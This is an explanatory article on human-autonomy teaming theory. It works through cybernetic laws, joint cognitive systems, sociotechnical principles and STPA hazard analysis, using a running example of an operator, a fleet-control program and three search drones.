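# Human-Autonomy Teaming Theory: Systems Accounts of People and Machines Working Together, and How Much Autonomy the Machine Should Have

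## What is a human-autonomy team, and what does it mean to treat it as a system?

A human-autonomy team is a group of at least one person and at least one partly self-directed machine that work interdependently toward a common goal. Examples include a pilot flying beside an uncrewed aircraft that picks its own manoeuvres and a rescue crew searching with drones. The field combines two older subjects. Researchers have studied military crews since the 1950s to find out what makes a human team work, and engineering psychologists have studied for decades what happens to people when a machine takes over part of their job. The terms "human-AI teaming", "human-machine teaming" and "human-agent teaming" mostly mean the same thing as "human-autonomy teaming".

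Some researchers treat the team as a system. They study the group as a whole and look for the causes of good or bad performance in how its members interact.

### What counts as a team

Most definitions of a human-autonomy team borrow from research on human teams. In 1992, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues defined a team as two or more people with assigned roles who depend on and adapt to one another in pursuit of a shared goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military operations in mind, keeps the shared goal and the interdependence but does not require every member to be human. Interdependence means that what one member does affects what another can or must do. A machine member also needs some autonomy in how it does its part.

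Under these criteria, the National Academies' committee does not count a soldier's helmet or map as a team member, even though the soldier relies on them, because neither has capabilities that interlock with the soldier's own. It also does not consider people a team if they each report separately to one officer and receive separate orders. By the same reasoning, three drones that obey one operator and never affect one another's work are three tools, even if their autopilots are good.

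Published definitions differ in what the machine must be able to do. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed the literature and found no consistent definition. Among the definitions they discuss, the one from Cuevas and colleagues requires only that people and AI systems need to collaborate and coordinate to finish the task. O'Neill and colleagues require a machine with high agency that communicates, conveys its intent and is interdependent with the people. They also require shared mental models, meaning compatible knowledge of the task and the team that lets members predict each other's behavior. A program that divides a search area among drones, and redivides it when a battery runs low, would meet Cuevas's definition but probably not O'Neill's.

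The wider definition is better for testing theories. If a group must have shared mental models to count as a team, researchers can't test whether teams do better with them than without them. The wider definition also sets aside the dispute over whether a machine deserves to be called a teammate.

### Automation and autonomy

Parasuraman and Riley's widely used definition describes automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform. The glossary of the National Academies' review reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations their designers did not program or anticipate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, in which automation does a narrow job under conditions that a designer or operator fixed beforehand, while autonomy can learn, generalise and to some degree direct its own actions.

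Lyons and colleagues give the example of a pilot who sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift. The pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily check what the autopilot does and has to take the drone's behaviour on trust. They conclude that, since all machines are deterministic, the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder".

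Separating automation from autonomy by predictability is of little use to a designer, because the same autopilot would count as automation for its pilot and as autonomy for a novice who cannot predict it. The premise is also dated. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, count non-deterministic behaviour among the defining traits of foundation models, the large general-purpose models trained on vast datasets.

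Autonomy is better described in relation to a particular task. The National Academies' committee, following Caldwell and Onken, asks "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". A person who may take an action only on command has low autonomy for that action, however capable they are. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into a "safe mode" when it detects certain faults has high autonomy for protecting itself.

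The spacecraft example brings out an ambiguity. Safe mode is a programmed response to listed conditions, so by the glossary in the same volume it is plain automation. One word is covering both what a machine is able to work out and what it may do without asking. The two come apart easily: a very capable program may need approval for every step, and a very simple one may have a free hand. (Berretta and colleagues add a further confusion, that "autonomy" in "human-autonomy teaming" might refer to the person's.)

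Machine autonomy here means the range of decisions and actions that a machine may take in a given task without a person's instruction or approval. A designer can set this range directly. Because it depends on the task, a drone has no single level of autonomy, although researchers have built scales that grade how a function is divided between person and machine. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, describes a similar shift in robotics, where the question has become which functions to give the robot, which to leave with the person, and how that split should change with the task.

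### Supervisory control and teaming

For most of the history of automation, people have supervised the machines they work with. In supervisory control, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan defined it, a person gives a computer occasional commands and receives occasional reports, while the computer runs a continuous control loop through motors and sensors. A pilot who sets an autopilot's heading and watches the instruments is a supervisor in this sense. Tsamados and colleagues list the supervisor's five jobs in Sheridan's order: plan the task, program the computer with the plan, monitor the result, intervene when something goes wrong or the goal has been reached, and learn from the experience.

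Tsamados and colleagues reserve the word "teaming" for arrangements in which tasks and roles shift during the work and the result comes out of the collaboration. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, contrast supervision with teamwork in engineering terms. Under supervision, the person sets the goal, watches and steps in, while the automatic controller only flies the aircraft. Members of a human team also establish roles, change who has authority over what, coordinate, and help one another do their parts. They maintain team cognition, which is the knowing, deciding and planning that the team does as a whole.

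A team can include a supervisor. The National Academies' committee reports general agreement in the field that a person should lead a human-autonomy team, and it rejects the idea that calling a group a team makes its members equal in authority or responsibility.

Tsamados and colleagues go further and argue that supervision is poorly suited to systems built on foundation models. These systems process data faster than a person can check it, and they can behave in so many ways that a supervisor can hardly know in advance what a fault would look like. As evidence that supervision is weak in general, they cite the US Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. After an investigation, the Army admitted that Patriot operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". This is good evidence that supervision can fail, but not that teaming would have done better. Tsamados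 and colleagues also concede that a shared picture of the task, their first requirement for teaming, is probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet.

The pressure to move beyond simple supervision comes partly from the growing number of machines each operator oversees. *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2022) describes a shift from several operators for each drone to one operator for several drones. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) argues that, because of this shift, research should ask how people and machines can work together effectively rather than how many machines one person can manage.

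### One operator, one program, three drones

Suppose a walker has gone missing in hilly country. An operator at a ground station directs the search with the help of a fleet-control program and three drones that carry cameras. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of human-factors research, gives the usual reasons for sending several aircraft: a group covers a large area more efficiently than one machine, and it can lose a member without much harm to the rest. (With only three drones the second advantage is slight.)

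The program needs no permission to divide the search area into strips, route the drones around high ground, reassign strips when a battery runs low, or call a drone home before its battery runs out. It must ask the operator before it sends a drone down for a closer look or outside the agreed area. The operator sets the area and the priorities, judges what the cameras pick up, and may take direct command of any drone.

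The first step in treating this group as a system is deciding what belongs to it. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines a system as a set of components that act together as a whole toward some common goal. The analyst chooses the boundary, and the handbook advises including the parts that the designers have some control over. Here, the system includes the operator, the program, the drones and the radio links, but not the hills, the weather or the walker. A ridge that blocks a signal is outside the system because designers cannot move it, though they can make a drone climb when it loses contact.

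A controller inside the boundary is a person or machine that acts on a controlled process and uses feedback to choose its next action. Feedback is information about the results of earlier actions. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives four conditions for control: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to observe its state, and contain a model of it. In a person, this process model is part of the mental model. In the fleet-control program, it is a map with some strips marked as searched.

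The search team's control loops are nested. In the innermost loop, each drone's autopilot controls the drone's flight without anyone outside the drone taking part. It changes the motor speeds, reads the drone's height, tilt and position from the sensors, and then corrects the motor speeds.

A larger loop runs around these three small ones. Its controller is the fleet-control program, and the process it controls is the spread of the drones over the ground still to be searched. The program sends each autopilot a route, receives position, battery level and signal strength in return, and uses them to update its map and issue new routes.

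The operator closes the outermost control loop, where the process being controlled is the whole search. The operator sends the program commands, such as "search the north valley first" or "permission granted for a closer look", and receives a map display and alerts. When the operator takes direct command of a drone, commands bypass the program and go straight to the drone's autopilot, video comes straight back to the operator, and the program has to plan around a drone it no longer directs. The operator has authority over that drone throughout, meaning the right to take a control action, whether or not anyone is using that right.

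These loops form a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below may do. The operator's search area limits the program's routes, and a route limits what the autopilot does with the motors. Information takes time to travel round every loop. Leveson attributes the delay to actuators that respond late, processes that change slowly and sensors that take readings only at intervals. Hills add another delay, because while a drone is behind a ridge and out of contact, the operator's map shows its last reported position.

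### How a team can fail when every member works

Systems theorists call a property emergent when it belongs to the whole system and to none of its parts, because it arises from the way the parts interact. Leveson's standard example is the safety of a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can test the valve alone to estimate its reliability, the probability that it will do what its specification requires, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to and when it opens.

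A system can be unsafe even when each part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software had a rule, apparently unknown to everyone involved, for substituting another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. Because an antenna was in the dummy's way, the software fired a live missile from a better position. Both the pilot and the software had done what they were supposed to do. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its landing legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which was normal for those sensors. The control software's process model then showed the spacecraft on the ground, so the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

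Nobody could have found the fault by checking the missile software alone, because substituting a well-placed missile is a sensible rule everywhere except in a test with a dummy. In hindsight, somebody should have written a better requirement, but seeing the need for it meant looking at the whole system. The handbook's cases were chosen to support its argument, so they show that such losses happen but not how common they are compared with losses from broken parts.

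The search team can fail in the same way. Suppose the program marks a strip as searched once a drone has flown its full length at the set height. A drone does so, but a spur of rock blocks its camera's view of the gully where the walker is. The operator sees the strip marked as searched and, as procedure requires, moves the fleet to the next valley. Ground that the map shows as searched but no camera has seen is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad conditions. Feedback about which ground the camera could see would remove this hazard, but more reliable drones would not, and neither would a more careful operator working from the same map.

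Coordination can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator sees a warm patch on one drone's video and tells the program to hold that drone above it until a ground party arrives. When the battery runs low, the program recalls the drone, as it is allowed to do. A notice appears on the screen among several others, but the operator still believes the drone is watching the patch. The program was right to save the drone, but the patch is now unwatched. Similar problems occur in practice. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes multi-drone missions run by Norway's defence research establishment, in which observers recorded degraded communication, unclear roles, and mismatched intent between operators and autonomous agents.

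## What do general theories of systems say about people and machines working together?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Its founders wanted results that held for any system, so that one theorem could cover a thermostat, a pilot, and an operator with a fleet of drones. Writers on human-autonomy teams still cite two of those results, the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem. Both are substantive, but they prove much less than people tend to claim. Later theories of joint work cover more of what a team does but are harder to state precisely.

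### Requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game set out in a table. Each row is a disturbance, something that pushes the system off course, such as a gust or a lost radio link. Each column is a response available to the regulator, Ashby's word for a controller. The regulator detects which disturbance has occurred and selects a response, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcomes to a few acceptable ones, whatever the disturbance. Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities, so nine kinds of disturbance have a variety of nine.

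The law requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance. With r disturbances and c responses, there are then at least r/c different outcomes.

The proof starts from the condition that an outcome appears at most once in each column of the table. With c columns, an outcome fills at most c cells and can cover at most c rows. The regulator must select one cell in every row, so covering all r rows takes at least r/c outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which means the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

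If the search team faces 12 kinds of disturbance and the operator has 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes remain, however skilled the operator is. The fleet-control program has 3 responses of its own, and how much they help depends on whether the operator and the program can act together.

| Who responds | Distinct responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 4 | 12/4 = 3 |
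| Operator or program, one at a time | 4 + 3 = 7 | 12/7, so 2 |
| Operator and program in combination | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12/12 = 1 |

These are best cases, and a real table can be worse. Suppose each of the 12 disturbances combines one of four wind directions with the loss of one of three drones. The operator can shift the flight lines in four ways, one for each wind, and the program can reassign a lost drone's strips in three ways, one for each drone. If both act, every combination ends with straight lines and all the strips flown.

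If only one of them can act at a time, the team can do no better than let the operator act every time. The operator can straighten the lines, but the lost drone's strips stay unflown, which leaves three possible outcomes. The program can share out the strips, but then every line is off in one of four directions. The program therefore adds nothing, even though the counting bound would have allowed two outcomes.

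So adding a capable machine to a team yields the product of the two sets of responses only if the members can combine them. Otherwise the result is closer to the sum. In the wind example they can combine them without communicating, because each monitors a different part of the disturbance. They have to communicate when the right response for one depends on what the other is doing. If the shared-out strips need different routes in a west wind, the program needs information about how the operator has shifted the lines.

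Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep coming. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is highest when many possibilities are equally likely. With D for the disturbances, R for the responses and E for the outcomes, the result is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

where H(R | D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. (The condition carries over: for any fixed response, the outcomes must be at least as uncertain as the disturbances.) The bracket measures how far the responses depend on the disturbances. An operator with forty buttons who cannot tell one disturbance from another will press them more or less at random, so the bracket is close to zero and the forty buttons do no good. Better sensors or a clearer display can raise the team's useful variety without adding a single new response.

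Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, object that variety can also fall without any matching response. Their example is a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. This is a fair objection to the slogan that "only variety can destroy variety", but Ashby's mathematics already allows for it. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the floor drops to r/(kc). If the drones' autopilots absorbed gusts well enough to make k equal to 3, the floor for the operator alone would fall from 3 to 1, so a steadier drone could help as much as a second controller.

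Norlander (2026), in *Cognitive Superiority*, a paper on military command, draws a stronger conclusion from the law than it supports. Norlander states the law as a rule that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Without counting disturbances or responses, Norlander then argues that systems which coordinate fixed parts by a preset plan violate the rule and so fail catastrophically. But the law is a fact about counting, so no system can violate it. A regulator with too few responses gets more outcomes, some of which may be harmless. Whether preset plans fail in war depends on which outcome follows from each disturbance and response, and the law does not determine that.

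### The good regulator theorem

One of Leveson's four conditions for control is that a controller must have a model of the process it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove a similar claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, but did not fully succeed. Model-building is therefore sound engineering advice for any team rather than a mathematical necessity.

They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given system state with the same action.

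To see why, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them and do just as well, which leaves one action per state.

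The theorem does not cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and the theorem shows only that these are needlessly complex. It also uses "model" in a very weak sense. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest good regulator is a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. Mathematically, a constant is a function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a model of the hole even though the hole's location has no effect on the putter.

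Thobani adds that a regulator could achieve low entropy without succeeding, by producing the same bad result every time. For example, a fleet that crashed on every flight would have the lowest possible entropy in its outcomes.

Attempts to repair the theorem have made it more precise, but they don't quite support the slogan. Control theorists developed a stricter version, the internal model principle, in which different states of the environment must correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. Its length tracks the height of the ground one for one, but hardly anyone would call it a model of the road. Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions about the system that an agent can use to guide its actions.

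In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth points out that a regulator can behave as if it had worked out the system's state without having done so internally, and looks for conditions under which it must work out the state internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if there are starting states from which the agent and its environment never leave a "good set", as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with each sensor reading, but these beliefs are part of the observer's description and may be trivial.

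None of this shows that the operator and the program in a human-autonomy team must each have a detailed model of the search, let alone that their models must agree. The argument for good process models rests on accidents like that of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had an incorrect model of the spacecraft's position, and these accidents support it better than the theorem does.

Designers can use the 1970 paper's distinction between regulators that respond to errors and those that detect the cause of the disturbance. Some variation always remains with the first kind, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond, while the second can in principle prevent the error. In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's skin detects an ice-cold wind, and its body makes more heat before its blood cools. The search operator whose drone left the warm patch learned of the recall only after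 it happened. A battery forecast ten minutes earlier would have left time to send a replacement.

### The person and the machine as one unit

Ashby's regulator can be anything that picks responses, including a person and a machine together. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the theory of joint cognitive systems from the early 1980s, made that pair their unit of analysis. Norlander, following Jens Rasmussen and colleagues, defines a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine that do this together, and the theory is about how well they keep control of their work.

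Hollnagel and Woods were reacting against the habit of comparing people with machines. Since 1951, designers have used lists by Paul Fitts and colleagues of what people do better and what machines do better to assign each function to one or the other. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023) collects the objections to this method. People end up with whatever the machine cannot do, plus the job of monitoring it for hours, which they do badly. The lists also treat ability as fixed, when it depends on the situation. The operator may be better than the program at recognising a person on video at noon, but worse in fog with a thermal camera. Assigning each function to one side also leaves no room for work that both should do at once.

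Treating the pair as the unit of analysis is a choice about where to look, so no experiment could show it to be false. It is useful for what it helps an investigator find. In the case of the unseen gully, an investigator who studied only the operator would conclude that the operator moved the fleet on too early. One who studied the operator and map together would notice that information about what the camera could see was missing. But a designer can't tell from "the pair lost control" which part to change. That requires a finer method, such as control-theoretic safety analysis.

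People and machines can be studied together without being equals, but some writers treat them as equals. Norlander defines a human-autonomy system as a joint cognitive system and describes its people and artefacts as "co-equal" components.

Sociotechnical theory applies similar thinking to whole workplaces. It began at the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth studied British coal mines around 1950. They found that a new mechanised method of cutting coal had broken up small groups of miners who organised their own work, and that productivity fell short of what was expected from the machinery. Their work led to the principle that social and technical arrangements should be designed together, called joint optimisation, because the best version of each alone may not make the best whole. For example, a search program tuned to cover the most ground per battery might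 switch between video feeds faster than any operator could judge them, so a slower program would find more walkers.

Ang, Sankaran and Liu extended the tradition to human-robot teams in 2025 with twelve principles, which STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system* (2026) summarises. Four are long-standing:

- joint optimisation
- participation by the people affected
- a mix of disciplines in the design team
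- "boundary controls", meaning deliberate design of the interfaces through which knowledge and information pass

The eight additions are adaptive autonomy, agile design, management of unpredictable behaviour, cognitive workload, ethics, shared sensemaking, transparency, and trustworthiness. Adaptive autonomy here means that levels of autonomy shift back and forth between people and robots in real time as the task and its context change.

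These principles make a reasonable checklist, but they give a designer little help when two of them conflict, as they soon would. A program that keeps changing how much it does on its own may relieve the operator at one moment and leave them working out who is flying what the next, so adaptive autonomy can add to the workload that the designer is meant to reduce under another principle. Likewise, joint optimisation rules out designing the human and machine halves separately, but it provides no common scale for weighing an operator's fatigue against another square kilometre searched.

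Naikar and colleagues' more basic complaint is that most models of people and automation assume one person and one machine. Responding to pandemics and wildfires involves many teams working across different places and shifts, with much networked equipment. In field studies of hospitals, emergency services, transport control rooms and military units, people take on one another's roles as the situation demands, sometimes without specific training. Naikar and colleagues conclude that human-AI systems will need to reorganise themselves in the same way, because nobody can plan for every event or coordinate everything from the centre. They propose bringing these ideas together through cognitive work analysis, a framework for designing complex work systems.

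The complaint is fair, and it applies to the three-drone search as described so far. A real search would have a ground party, a police coordinator and perhaps a second operator taking over at dusk. By Ashby's arithmetic, four members with 4 responses each have 16 responses if they act one at a time, but 256 if they can combine them freely. But the field studies are of people, so they cannot confirm the prediction that machines could step into other members' roles as smoothly and that teams would do better if they did.

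### Separate members or a merged whole

*Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) considers how tightly a team should be joined. In a multi-agent system, each member, human or artificial, keeps its own boundary, makes its own decisions and cooperates with the others through agreed protocols. Such a system, which the paper compares to an ecosystem, adapts by rearranging the relations between its members. In a "Centaurian" system, which the paper compares to an organism, the person and the machine merge into one decision-making unit, and the system adapts by changing internally. One system can also alternate between the two forms, keeping its members separate for routine work and merging them for new or ambiguous situations.

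Both designs share a framework of three "communication spaces". The surface space contains the points of contact with the outside, such as screens and sensors. The observation space translates and routes messages, and the computation space is where decisions happen. In the search team, these would roughly be the video and map display, the software that turns a detection into an alert, and route planning.

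The formal model for Centaurian systems is the coloured Petri net. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, connected by transitions. A transition can fire only when every place that feeds it holds the tokens it needs. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition leads to. In a coloured net, tokens carry types or data, and transitions can have extra conditions. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi give the example of a transition called "Assign Task", which fires only when it has a planning token from a language model and an approval token from a person.

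The net represents an approval rule precisely, but it is hard to see what has merged. The model plans and the person approves, each with a distinct job and a clear boundary, so the same diagram would also serve as an example of a multi-agent system. The net shows who must supply what before something happens, but not whether the suppliers count as one unit or two. A designer could drop that distinction without losing anything from the diagram.

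Multi-agent systems need a different kind of model because their members join and leave, while a standard Petri net has a fixed structure. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi propose giving each agent its own net, with messages passing between them, and adding higher-level nets that can be reconfigured during operation. In their abstract, they present these reconfigurable nets as the counterpart to the coloured ones, but in their conclusion they leave building them to future research. They support the framework with two illustrations, a robot swarm coordinated by satellite and a commercial assistant that learns to operate applications, and report no measurements of team performance for either.

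Petri nets are also useful to a designer because existing software can check which states a net can reach. Suppose the designer of the search team lets the program recall a drone only after it has both a low-battery token and an acknowledgement from the operator. An analysis would confirm that the program can no longer recall the drone from the warm patch without the operator's acknowledgement. It would also reveal a state in which the operator is busy, no acknowledgement comes, and the drone hovers until its battery dies. The designer can then add a time limit before anyone flies the mission.

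### Lawless's theory of interdependence

William Lawless makes the most ambitious proposal of the group, a physics of teams, in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022). He starts from the claim that no amount of data about individuals adds up to a description of a team, because what makes a team work disappears when researchers take it apart. Game theory and laboratory studies deal with closed systems, in which the only uncertainty comes from the model itself. Lawless's theory is meant for real teams, which work in open systems and face uncertainty, competition or conflict from outside.

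At its centre is a trade-off that Lawless and Sofge (2022), in *Interdependence*, write as

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

where Δ stands for uncertainty and C is a constant. The form recalls the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. Structure is the way the members and their roles fit together. A restaurant with a cook, a waiter and a cashier has complementary roles, so its members have few degrees of freedom and the structure has low entropy. In the theory, producing the least entropy in a team's structure promotes the greatest production of entropy in its performance.

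Lawless and Sofge predict from this that highly interdependent teams will outperform the same people working independently, and that systems will work best when members can choose their partners freely. They expect an organisation that suppresses disagreement to look well run from outside but be unable to innovate. They also expect competitors to look for weak points in one another's structure, and expect that search to drive mergers and alliances.

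The evidence for this is retrospective. Lawless and Sofge cite psychological concepts that later ran into trouble, such as ego depletion, as cases where people were certain about a concept but uncertain about behaviour. They also cite Chinese theft of US government personnel records and Amazon's use of data from its own sellers. Lawless's main case is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, treated as the failure of a two-member team, the car and its operator. Lawless concludes that a machine should tell its human partners when it detects a change in context that affects the team. This is good advice, but it follows just as well from ordinary reasoning about feedback.

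Nobody could test the equation as Lawless and Sofge state it, because they give no procedure for measuring either uncertainty and no value for C. The consequences they state also do not always follow from the equation. For example, they write that uncertainty about behaviour grows exponentially as uncertainty about a concept reaches its minimum, but if the product of the two is constant, uncertainty about behaviour grows only in inverse proportion.

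The theory can also accommodate results that seem to conflict. It predicts that the best teams have complementary roles. Yet Lawless cites a finding that the worst-performing science teams were interdisciplinary and takes it as support, arguing that those teams must have fitted together poorly. Without a way to measure fit before seeing the results, the opposite finding would also have counted as support.

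Lawless calls the work "physics-in-progress" and distrusts laboratory tests because a laboratory is a closed system. Researchers could still test the equation in the field by having search crews fly many exercises over unfamiliar ground, with strictly separate roles on some days and overlapping roles on others. They would decide in advance how to measure the uncertainty in who does what and the uncertainty in the results. If the crews with separate roles also had steadier results, the equation would be wrong.

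## How can a team be analysed as several controllers of one process?

Hazard analysts treat a team as a system by drawing it as several controllers that act on one process. They then ask which commands could lead to harm if given or withheld. Most of this work uses STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson built around the feedback loop.

### STAMP and STPA

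Older accident models describe a chain of events, such as moisture getting into a tank, the metal corroding, and the tank bursting under pressure. Engineers who use these models estimate how likely each event is, combine the probabilities, and add barriers to break the chain. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that this calculation assumes failures are random and largely independent, which is not true of software or people. Hardware can violate the assumption too. One maker of aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft did not move, because the malfunction had also cut their power.

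STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A system has to stay within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. This can happen even when no part breaks. In 2012 a Tupolev landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but this pushed the aircraft forward and it hit a highway embankment. In STAMP's terms, the software and the pilots were two controllers with wrong process models. The software's model had the aircraft still in the air, and the pilots' model had the reversers working. A designer would look for feedback that could have corrected either model.

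STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this reasoning before an accident, ideally before anyone has built the system. It has four steps.

The analyst begins with the losses that the people involved refuse to accept. For the search team, these might be the walker's death, injury to someone on the ground, and a wrecked drone. The analyst then lists the hazards, which must be kept separate from their causes. For example, a drone in the air without enough charge to get home is a hazard, and a battery failure is a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "every drone in the air must have enough charge to get home."

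The second step is to draw the control structure. For the search team this is the hierarchy of loops already described.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. Each answer has to state the context, because few commands are unsafe in every context. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, an operator approves plans that a fleet controller proposes, and approval is unsafe if it comes so late that the plan no longer fulfils the mission's objectives.

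In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller would do that. In the same example, the fleet controller updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing the latest version. Nothing is broken, and limiting how often the fleet controller may revise a plan would help, but telling the operator to hurry would not. The analyst also looks for good commands that never take effect, such as a recall sent to a drone behind a ridge.

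### Describing a team of controllers

Standard STPA can handle several controllers, but it offers little guidance on how they work together. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi's extension starts with seven structural dimensions that describe any interaction between controllers:

- **Types of controller:** two people, a person and a machine, or two machines
- **Hierarchy:** one supervises the other, they are peers, or a mix
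- **Intent:** cooperative, adversarial or with mixed motives
- **Connectivity:** global, local or disconnected
- **Information exchange:** active messages, passive observation, or none, so that each has to predict the other
- **Roles and responsibilities:** prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc
- **Origins:** the controllers were designed together or first meet in the field

The search team is mostly a supervised, cooperative pairing of a person and a machine that engineers designed together. If another rescue service arrived with its own drone, the two teams would first meet in the field. They might have no common way to exchange messages, and would then have to watch each other or guess.

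The structure influences what the controllers can do together. Kopeikin and colleagues identify nine "collaborative control dynamics" and draw each as a small diagram of controllers and processes. The nine are described below, as applied to a search that may grow to include a second operator.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have compatible models of the work (shared mental models, in other writers' terms) | Operator and program both count the gully as unsearched |
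| Lateral coordination | Controllers exchange information without one commanding the other | Two operators agree who covers the ridge |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies a part of another's loop | The program flies the drone while the operator judges the video |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may take the same action | Operator and program may both recall a drone |
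| Transfer of authority | The right to take an action passes from one controller to another | The operator hands drone 3 back to the program |
| Dynamic authority | The actions open to each controller change during the work | The operator lets the program order closer looks for an hour |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | One of two equal operators takes charge |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or processes join or leave | A fourth drone arrives |
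| Dynamic connectivity | Links between members open and close | A ridge cuts off drone 2 |

The categories overlap. Handing drone 3 back to the program is a transfer of authority, but it is also dynamic authority because it changes what each controller may do. This overlap does no harm in a checklist, which is meant to prompt questions, but it matters more when someone counts the cases in each category.

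Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including those in drone light shows, formation flying, and ground stations that assist an airline pilot flying alone. One was between collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft, which coordinate with each other and with their own crews. All nine dynamics appeared in the sample, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already flying.

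Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, repeat the caveat that their set of systems is "not necessarily representative", because they came across most of them while reading about teaming. This barely weakens the first finding, since a few examples are enough to show that designers are attempting each dynamic. The second finding is much weaker, because people who write about teaming tend to propose team-like designs, and a design that exists only on paper can include any number of dynamics.

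### Sixteen combinations for two controllers

The extension, called STPA-Teaming, centres on a search for unsafe *combinations* of control actions. Suppose drone 2 is hovering over the warm patch, its battery is low, and the ground party is still some way off. The two relevant actions are recalling drone 2 and sending a replacement. The operator and the program may each take either action, both or neither, which gives four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

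Assume that a second recall order does no harm, but that two replacements would fly to the same spot at the same height.

| | Program does neither | Program only recalls | Program only replaces | Program does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator does neither** | Battery runs out | Patch unwatched | Battery runs out | Safe |
| **Operator only recalls** | Patch unwatched | Patch unwatched | Safe | Safe |
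| **Operator only replaces** | Battery runs out | Safe | Battery runs out, drones too close | Drones too close |
| **Operator does both** | Safe | Safe | Drones too close | Drones too close |

Only six of the sixteen combinations are safe. The second column shows why examining the program alone is not enough. The program correctly recalls drone 2 in all four rows, but the patch still goes unwatched in two of them, depending on what the operator does. A careful analyst using ordinary STPA could catch this by including the operator's behaviour in the context of the command, but with the table, the analyst has to check every combination.

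In a further table, on timing, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings for two controllers and two actions, such as one controller ending its action before the other starts a different one.

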